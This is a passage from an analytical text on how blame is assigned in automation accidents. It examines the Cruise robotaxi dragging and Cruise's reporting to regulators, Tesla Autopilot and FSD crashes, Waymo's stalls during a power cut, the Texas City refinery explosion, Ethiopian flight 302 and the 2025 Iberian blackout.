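Waymo has released the research code for its new driver model under a licence that allows research, teaching and publication but not commercial use. Academics can therefore test the model without access to the car. The licence might not cover an expert hired by the injured girl's family for a lawsuit.

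Outsiders also have trouble establishing how often driverless cars crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had a 68 percent lower rate of crashes worth reporting to the police than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of the cars' crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the United States has no national requirement to report driverless mileage and other companies publish little or none. An investigator can count those companies' crashes in fog or near schools but can't tell whether the count is high for the distance driven.

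## Road vehicles: the other driver, the weather and the power cut

A company that blames its car's surroundings can usually cite a real external factor. Cruise could cite a hit-and-run driver, Tesla a bright sky and Waymo a power cut, and each contributed to harm or disruption. Asking the questions that distinguish an environmental trigger from a specification gap shows how much of each incident these factors explain.

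### The hit-and-run in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street at Market Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Two cars with a green light were driving towards her side by side. In the right lane was an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and in the left lane was a Nissan with a human driver. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath.

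Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines, and the main events were these:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
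|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph; the robotaxi is at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
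| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph; the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds make the software abandon the manoeuvre |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

Early news reports said that a robotaxi had hit a woman but didn't mention the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her first, so its executives had good reason to correct the reports. One of them called it an "exonerating video". Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her, which the team didn't yet know was false.

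At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues in Cruise's incident channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at a 6:45 a.m. meeting and decided not to change the public statement, which had been an honest mistake at midnight but which they now knew was wrong. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop, and the video they showed ended at the moment of impact.

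Cruise's staff planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions. During preparation for a meeting with NHTSA, the federal vehicle regulator, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to notes. But in three of the four meetings that day, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. An hour later, it filed a written crash report that left out the dragging, although the form asked for post-crash details. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there was nothing to update. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a written crash report to NHTSA until early November.

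Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership and its "myopic focus" on the Nissan, and concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise had sent the whole video to one agency and played it without trouble to the city's police, fire and transport officials. That makes a planned cover-up unlikely, but Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and didn't interview the regulators.

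Federal prosecutors took a harsher view. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility in November 2024 for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case on condition that Cruise reform its safety compliance. Cruise also paid California's utilities commission $112,500 to settle similar allegations, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. A company may accept a charge to end a case, so the agreement doesn't establish what any particular employee intended. It still carries more weight than the conclusion of a law firm Cruise had hired.

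### Why the robotaxi pulled over

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact was. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, which the software ranked as less severe, the robotaxi was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop out of the way of traffic.

The software used its most recent track of the object to work out where the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

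Even so, the robotaxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software searched for a place to stop further over.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. The but-for test doesn't support that ranking, because correcting either error alone would have kept the robotaxi from moving again. Exponent did use the test well on another possible cause. The software had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference, because it treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person when it chose how to respond to a collision.

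Both errors were inside Cruise's system. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which suggests that the software did what its designers had asked. If so, the dragging came from a specification gap, because nothing required the robotaxi to locate the person or get a human's permission before it moved again. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He also suggests that engineers might have designed it to clear the lane by itself because Cruise's cars had repeatedly stalled and blocked traffic, which drew loud public complaints.

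The hit-and-run driver doesn't explain the dragging, although it would not have happened without him. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what it was before driving on. A competent driver could therefore have prevented the extra injury.

The remedy matches this part of the finding. According to NHTSA (2025), Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the new software would have kept the robotaxi stationary.

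### Whether the first impact was unavoidable

The case for blaming the Nissan is much stronger when it comes to the robotaxi's first contact with the woman. When Cruise published the two reports, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent wrote more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

Exponent's own figures are less favourable to Cruise. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi had to issue a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before it would have reached her. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so the robotaxi's software would have had about 2.1 seconds to act if it had treated that first impact as an emergency, but would have had to brake at once if it had waited until she landed in the lane.

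Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It assumed that a driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, which add up to more than the 2.9 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's contact with her. But adding the times is too pessimistic, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same spot. A driver who responded to the Nissan's impact in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before contact, slightly ahead of the deadline that Exponent calculated for the robotaxi. Most of the 2-to-3-second range is still too slow, and some drivers wouldn't have noticed the impact in the next lane, so Exponent is probably right about a typical driver, although "unavoidably" is too strong.

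The comparison also leaves out what the car did before the emergency, which is what Koopman criticizes, as in the Santa Monica crash. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action to protect them. A slower car would have had more room when she came back.

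Whether it was foreseeable that the woman would end up back in the robotaxi's lane depends partly on how the crash is described. Cruise's chief executive called it an "edge case", and Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. According to Koopman, its staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" about the demand that a car keep track of a person through such an impact. The full sequence is bizarre, but an engineer writing a requirement would say more plainly that somebody hit in the next lane may end up in the robotaxi's lane. About 4.8 seconds before contact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own, and didn't consider what would happen if they met each other.

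That omission looks like another specification gap, and the recall didn't address it. NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but the recall dealt only with behaviour after a collision. Cruise gave the agency 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which had ended in a collision. By January 2025 Cruise had ceased operating and none of its software was on public roads, so NHTSA closed the investigation. The commissioned reports also left questions unanswered, because Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety of Cruise's vehicles and Exponent excluded the company's overall safety systems and culture.

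The environment, in this case another driver, explains a good deal of the first impact if we judge the robotaxi against a typical human driver, but less if we judge it against a computer with sensors on every side, which is how robotaxi companies usually describe their product.

### The bright sky at Williston

Tesla gave its best-known environmental explanation after a fatal crash near Williston, Florida. On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A with its Autopilot driver assistance on when a truck turned left across the highway. The car struck the side of the truck's trailer, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. In its first public statement, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky.

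This may well describe what the camera recorded, but it implies that Autopilot would have worked under a duller sky. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Tesla hadn't designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Engineers had built the automatic braking of the time mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. On that evidence, the bright sky may not pass the but-for test, because the car might have hit the truck under a duller sky too.

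The crossing truck contributed much more to the crash than the sky did. The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention as the probable cause, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to that overreliance by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's own guidance warned against. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, said Tesla had let Brown use Autopilot "outside of the environment for which it was designed", according to Good Morning America.

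Autopilot had no means of restricting its use to suitable roads. This points to a specification gap and weakens the defence, which a manufacturer may offer, that the driver ignored the manual. To address this gap, the NTSB recommended that all carmakers prevent such systems from operating on roads they don't suit, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Tesla automation faulted by NTSB in 2016 fatal Florida crash* (2017).

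NHTSA had already investigated the same crash. It examined whether Tesla's automatic braking or Autopilot "may not function as designed" and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect (NHTSA, 2017). The two agencies can both be right, even though they seem to disagree, because a system that ignores crossing trucks may function exactly as its engineers designed it. An investigator who checks only whether a system works as designed will find implementation faults but miss specification gaps.

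### Sun glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that steers and brakes on ordinary streets but still requires a driver to supervise it. The agency had reports of four crashes in which FSD was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

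Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the change included software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. So unlike the warehouse robot, whose designers had no rule for a white image, FSD had a safeguard for this condition.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall. By then the agency had nine incidents on record, including one fatal crash and two with injuries. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In several, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

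The sun is plainly an environmental trigger here, and a foreseeable one, since anyone driving west in the evening faces it. Whether the safeguard's failure was an implementation fault or a specification gap depends on the requirements in documents that Tesla holds. It was an implementation fault if Tesla required the software to recognise glare, and a specification gap if the requirement covered a dirty or blocked lens but not a camera dazzled by the sun. The timing of the alert needs the same check. A requirement to "warn the driver" is too weak unless it states how many seconds the driver must have, as Uber's alarm in Tempe showed.

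The supervising driver is only a partial safeguard in these cases. Tesla could argue that the driver is meant to cover them and can see fog as well as any camera. But the driver can't see how much of the road the software can no longer detect, and low sun makes it harder for the driver to see just when the system needs help.

Tesla has since updated the detection software. Its own analysis indicated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. It apparently would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA (2026) planned to assess how well the updated software detects poor visibility, what warnings it gives and which vehicles can run it. The agency also planned to examine six additional incidents that may be related. The count could still be incomplete, since Electrek reports that the agency suspects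 Tesla of under-reporting such crashes.

NHTSA was still gathering evidence some 20 months after the investigation began. On July 2, 2026, it asked Tesla for more information about FSD's potential failure to detect poor visibility and alert drivers in time to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

### The jury that divided the fault

A jury must decide the shares of blame, which an investigator can leave open. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to state them as percentages.

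In April 2019, about 19 months after the NTSB told carmakers to keep systems like Autopilot off unsuitable roads, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

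Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted he hadn't been watching the road. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault but argued that Tesla had sold a defective system, let drivers use it on roads it wasn't meant for and encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent.

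The jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla, which it found 33 percent at fault, owed about $42.6 million of that. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which it didn't divide by fault because they were meant to punish Tesla. Tesla's total was therefore about $243 million, or roughly 74 percent of all the damages awarded. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

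The 33 percent figure reflects the jury's judgment of how badly each party had behaved, which is a reasonable way to divide damages but doesn't measure how much each contributed to the crash. McGee's inattention and the fact that Autopilot would run on that road were probably both necessary for the crash, so, as with the wet warehouse floor, there is no unique way to split the cause between them. Either a better Autopilot or a driver who left his phone on the floor might have prevented this crash entirely, so the verdict isn't evidence that a better Autopilot would prevent a third of such crashes.

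The verdict shows that a driver's fault does not necessarily clear the manufacturer. The jury agreed with Tesla that the driver was at fault and assigned him most of the blame, but it still held Tesla partly responsible for selling a system that left so much to him.

### The dark traffic signals

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. A company spokesperson said that because of the scale of the outage, some cars had stayed stopped longer than usual while they confirmed the state of the intersections.

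Three days later Waymo published a fuller explanation. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as California's rules require, and its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the software sometimes also sent requests for a remote worker to confirm its assessment of the situation. The outage caused a spike in these requests, a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its service was small.

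An invented example shows how a sensible check can fail in this way. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On a normal evening, each car asks for help once every 300 minutes, so the workers get about 3.3 requests a minute and can handle 20. During a power cut, each car meets so many dark signals that it asks for help every 15 minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, that would mean more than 60 requests a minute, more than three times what the workers can handle.

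A waiting car doesn't send new requests, so the backlog stops growing once most of the fleet is standing still. With 20 answers a minute shared among 1,000 cars, each car gets one every 50 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and stands in the road for the other 35, so about 700 cars are stationary at any moment, even though every car and worker is doing what the company asked.

The outage caused the dark signals and some of the congestion, since human drivers also had to negotiate intersections without lights. But Waymo's decisions were the reason a car programmed to follow the rule for a dark signal needed permission to do so, and the reason too few people were available to give it.

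Power cuts are foreseeable in California, and one that darkens a single traffic signal usually darkens many. Waymo had a requirement for dark signals, and by its account the cars met it. The gap was the assumption that the cars' requests would arrive mostly independently, a few at a time. To find it, the company would have had to simulate a large part of the fleet sending requests at once, because testing a car at one dark signal, or at 7,000 of them one after another, wouldn't have revealed the problem.

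This conclusion rests mostly on Waymo's own account, which is believable because the company admits a weakness in its design. The post gave the number of successful crossings but not how many cars stalled, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. An investigator would need the missing numbers to separate the effect of the backlog from that of ordinary traffic. The California Public Utilities Commission said soon after the outage that it was looking into what had happened.

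Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts in their area, so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, but it also removes some useful human checks. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman because it moved without waiting for a person who was seconds away from seeing her, whereas Waymo's cars blocked streets because they waited. A rule about when to ask for help therefore has to distinguish between a car that may have just hit somebody, which should stay still however long the answer takes, and a car at an empty intersection with dead lights. The second car also needs a safe default for when nobody answers, such as leaving the intersection and parking at the kerb.

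## Industrial and aircraft automation: the operators, the bird and the grid

Companies and governments argued about the causes of accidents in automated systems long before robotaxis existed. After an accident at its Texas refinery, BP stressed its workers' mistakes, while federal investigators put more weight on instruments and budgets. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, two official bodies disagreed about whether a bird or an electrical fault had triggered the crash. When Spain and Portugal lost power in 2025, the Spanish government, the grid operator and the power companies disagreed about who had failed to control the voltage. The investigators in these cases had far more time and access than anyone has yet had with an AI agent.

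### Texas City: the level that fell while the tower filled

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 contract workers and injured 180 people. That morning a crew was restarting a 170-foot tower that separates the light and heavy components of gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into it for about three hours while none flowed out. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum beneath the stack.

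In May BP released an interim version of its *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005). It concluded that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed the start-up procedure or if somebody had intervened earlier. Ross Pillari, president of BP Products North America, called the start-up mistakes "surprising and deeply disturbing", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion*. BP then dismissed several employees.

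The interim report was broader than Pillari's remark suggests, because it also criticised absent supervisors, the position of the trailers and the lack of a flare. But BP published it before anyone had tested the tower's instruments. In late June, an investigator from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) told reporters that several alarms had failed. A BP spokesman replied that the company's team had assumed this and that BP stood by the dismissals, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005). If the team assumed this, its report should have explained how the crew could have known that the tower was overfull.

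CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares the level on the control-room display with the actual level, which investigators calculated afterwards:

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The explosion came 16 minutes after the last of these readings.

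The level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed a weight. Once liquid covered the whole weight, the force depended only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell as the tower filled. The transmitter was also miscalibrated, probably because its data sheet was out of date. The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so the false reading looked normal to him.

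The backups were also unreliable. A separate high-level alarm, set at about eight feet, had failed during the night and nobody had noticed. The alarm linked to the transmitter sounded at 3:09 a.m. but stayed on until the explosion, so it gave the day crew no new warning. A glass gauge on the side of the tower had been too dirty to read for several years. Staff had reported the faulty transmitter before the start-up, but supervisors had decided there wasn't time to repair it.

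The board operator could still have worked out that the tower was filling. His displays showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and about 4,100 coming out. The outflow figure was wrong too, since the valve was closed, but even on those numbers the tower was gaining almost 16,000 barrels a day. Over three hours that is about 2,000 barrels, more than half of what the tower could hold. But the two figures were on different screens, and the procedure had no step for comparing them. He was also running two other units, and he had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

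### Whether following the procedure would have helped

BP's claim about the procedure passes the but-for test. The procedure told the crew to put the outlet valve on automatic and hold the transmitter's reading at 50 percent. The reading stayed far above that all morning, so if the crew had set the valve to automatic, it should have opened and let liquid out, even with a faulty transmitter.

But CSB investigators reviewed the electronic records of all 19 start-ups since April 2000, including the fatal one. In 15 of them, crews had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range, so dismissing one crew does little to end the practice. Only one start-up kept both level and pressure within limits. The crews overfilled the tower because too little liquid could damage the furnace and they didn't know the danger of too much. Managers could have seen the same records, but they investigated none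 of these start-ups and certified the procedure as up to date every year.

Cost cutting is harder to connect to the explosion, though some links are specific. In 1999 BP cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly 25 percent and merged two control-board jobs into one. After the company added a third unit to that job, its own assessment found that running all three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting start-ups. In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the vent stack to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option. The link to the further 25 percent cut that BP aimed for in 2005 is weaker, because that cut had little time to take effect before the explosion in March.

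The miscalibrated transmitter and the silent alarm were implementation faults, because the plant's design relied on both working. The lack of any automatic device to stop the inflow was a specification gap, and two earlier overfills, both in 1994, are evidence that the danger was foreseeable. In one, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty transmitter misled the crew. In the other, a tower at a Texaco refinery in Wales overfilled in a similar way, and the British safety regulator responded by recommending an automatic shutdown of the inflow.

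The CSB concluded that organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP had caused the disaster. It agreed that the crew had made errors, but quoted the safety expert Trevor Kletz, who compared blaming accidents on human failing to blaming falls on gravity. BP partly adopted this view in a December announcement, *Texas City Final Report* (2005), in which it accepted responsibility for management failures as well as employees' mistakes. By then the people nearest the controls had lost their jobs, as the idea of the moral crumple zone would predict.

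### Flight 302: a bird or an electrical fault

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The plane, a Boeing 737 MAX, had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went much above 15.

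The 737 MAX also had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. On that flight MCAS used only the left sensor's data, so it repeatedly pushed down the nose of a plane that had been climbing normally.

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, they named these uncommanded nose-down inputs as the probable cause and reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. They attributed the false reading to electrical problems that had existed since Boeing built the plane. The NTSB, which took part because the plane was American, objected within days. It accepted that MCAS had a central role but said an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor.

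Both sides had the same flight data, which recorded a failure of the left sensor's heater within seconds of the false reading. Ethiopia's investigators believed that an electrical fault had disabled the heater and that this had led to the false reading. But the heater is in the vane, so a bird that broke off the vane would have caused both failures at once. The NTSB also argued that the later readings matched a sensor whose vane was missing. Although nobody found a bird, the NTSB's explanation seems more likely.

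The Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB each had connections to an interested party. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and a production defect would put the blame on Boeing. Boeing gave the NTSB technical advice during the investigation, and a bird strike would not be a manufacturing error. Still, the NTSB had already criticised Boeing in 2019 for testing how pilots would respond to MCAS without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

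The finding about the single sensor holds whichever of them is right, because MCAS would have responded the same way to a reading of 74.5 degrees from a broken vane or a bad circuit. An earlier crash, in which nobody suggested a bird was involved, confirms this. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after MCAS acted on a sensor that a repair shop had set about 21 degrees too high.

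Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by up to about 59 degrees on flight 302, so the new check would have kept MCAS off on both. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because pilots can fly the plane safely without MCAS.

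The flaw in the old software was a specification gap, because MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, which made a false reading much more dangerous.

The trigger still matters for other purposes. If the plane left the factory with an electrical defect, others from the same production line may have it too, and airlines should inspect them. If the trigger was a bird, the remedy on the ground is to keep birds away from runways.

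### How much the crew's actions mattered

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told pilots that if the tail began moving by itself, they should use the electric trim switches to reduce the force on the control column, then cut the power to the tail's motor. The crew of flight 302 cut the power while the nose was still trimmed down and the engines were still at take-off thrust. At the resulting speed, the two pilots couldn't turn the wheel that moves the tail by hand. The power came back on, probably because the pilots wanted to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

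Flightradar24 notes that the Ethiopian report does not address human factors or crew actions. The NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to reduce thrust, and wanted the airline's preparation of its pilots listed as a contributing factor. France's accident investigators, who also took part, said the crew's actions had played a role even before MCAS first activated.

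The NTSB is probably right that the crew could have saved the plane by reducing thrust and trimming the nose back up, so the Ethiopian report is incomplete without their actions. But the pilots had to do this within minutes, at low altitude, while an alarm falsely warned them of a stall. In its safety case for MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. An investigator who finds that a crew didn't do so should also ask whether the assumption was reasonable, and the Lion Air crash was strong evidence that it wasn't.

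A full account would include both findings. The NTSB proposed listing the crew's actions alongside MCAS in the probable cause, but giving the two about equal prominence seems to put too much weight on the crew's actions. Better training would have helped pilots handle this failure, whereas comparing the sensors prevents a single bad reading from activating MCAS.

### The Iberian blackout: from the weather to the voltage

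At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Within hours, news organisations quoted a statement attributed to REN, Portugal's grid operator, which said extreme temperature changes in Spain had caused an "induced atmospheric vibration" in high-voltage lines. REN denied having issued the statement, and Spain's weather agency said it had detected no unusual atmospheric phenomena or sudden temperature changes that day. If the story had been true, the cause would have been environmental, and no company or regulator would have been at fault.

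In June the Spanish government presented its own report, which attributed the blackout to excessive voltage and too little capacity to control it. The report criticised Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, for scheduling only ten of the conventional plants that help to control voltage, the fewest of any day that year, and for not replacing one that became unavailable the evening before. It also criticised some of the plants that were running, and were paid to control voltage, for doing less than they should have.

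Red Eléctrica published a separate report a day later, defending its planning and saying there would have been no blackout if the conventional plants had performed as required. Aelec, the association of large power companies, replied that the plants had met their obligations and that Red Eléctrica was responsible for scheduling enough of them. The government had an interest as well, because the state owns a fifth of Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, and its energy policy depends on renewables.

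To follow the dispute, it helps to know what reactive power is. This is power that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Voltage rises when the grid has more of it than connected equipment absorbs. The collapse went roughly like this:

1. Late in the morning, voltage and frequency began to swing across the grid. Red Eléctrica connected more lines and reduced exports to steady them. This worked, but it left lines lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.
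2. Some plants quickly reduced their output and absorbed less reactive power as a result, so voltage rose.
3. A connection near Granada shut off at 12:32:57. Plants and substations have automatic protection that disconnects them when voltage gets too high, to save the equipment.
4. A disconnected plant absorbs no reactive power at all. Voltage therefore rose further for the plants that were left, and more of them disconnected.
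5. With so much generation gone, automatic systems cut off some customers to balance supply and demand. This lightened the load on the lines and pushed voltage up again.
6. By 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the loss near Granada, the system had collapsed.

Each automatic disconnection protected a piece of equipment and made conditions worse for everything still connected.

### Whether the plants had a duty to control voltage

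Most Spanish wind and solar plants operated under rules that fixed the ratio between the useful power they produced and the reactive power they absorbed. Suppose a solar plant absorbs one unit of reactive power for every five units of useful power. At an output of 500 megawatts it absorbs 100 units, and at 300 megawatts it absorbs only 60, whatever the voltage. A plant with dynamic voltage control would absorb more as voltage rose. Modern solar equipment can do this, but the rules didn't require it.

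This was a specification gap, because the plants that kept to their fixed ratio followed the rules and still helped voltage rise when they reduced output. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, had already run a pilot project on voltage control by renewables, so the need for it was foreseeable. In June 2025, a few weeks after the blackout, the CNMC approved a rule that lets wind and solar plants provide dynamic control. It made further temporary changes to the operating rules in October, when Red Eléctrica warned of new rapid swings in voltage.

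The gap doesn't explain everything, and different plants and companies fall into different categories:

| What happened | Likely type of cause |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants kept a fixed ratio, as the rules required | Specification gap |
| Conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than their rules required | Implementation fault, if the government and Red Eléctrica are right |
| Plants disconnected before voltage reached the permitted limit | Implementation fault |
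| Plants disconnected at the permitted limit, but too many did so together | Specification gap |
| Red Eléctrica scheduled few conventional plants | Implementation fault if its rules required more; otherwise a specification gap |

The most thorough account of the 2025 Iberian blackout is the final report of a 49-member European expert panel, published in March by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026). The panel's chairs came from two grid operators that the blackout hadn't affected. It found many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output and the disconnection of generators in Spain. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel called the system's inability to control overvoltage a "key" factor.

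These findings support part of each party's case against the others. The panel's members included grid operators and regulators, and ENTSO-E's description of them mentions no power companies, so the companies might doubt the panel's neutrality. But the panel's earlier factual report, quoted in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, says it is "not intended to allocate liability or responsibility to any party". According to Digital Substation, the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few high-speed measuring devices.

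In the political argument over renewable energy, critics blamed Spain's reliance on solar power, which was providing more than half of the electricity just before the blackout. That reliance did matter, because so much of the supply came from plants that took no active part in controlling voltage, but the plants took no part mainly because of the grid rules. If Spain had kept the rule and built fewer solar plants, the gap would have remained, though it would have affected less of the supply.

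The CNMC now has to decide on liability. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the CNMC expects to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the CNMC had calculated the first fines by early December 2026, and that its cases over very serious infringements included those against Redeia and the power company Iberdrola.

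The fines won't be a good guide to what caused the blackout, because the CNMC can't punish a plant for obeying an inadequate rule. The CNMC also approves the operating rules, and it can't bring a case against itself for its delay in changing them.

### What changes when the system learns

In each of these accidents, automation or the people using it depended on something that had no effective independent check. The Texas City crew had one level reading and no working backup, and MCAS took its readings from one sensor. Spain's grid relied on a few conventional plants to control voltage, and few of the others did. Different triggers could have led to much the same outcome, so arguing about the bird did little to clear Boeing. A CAST analysis would classify all three as problems of feedback or control, whatever the trigger.

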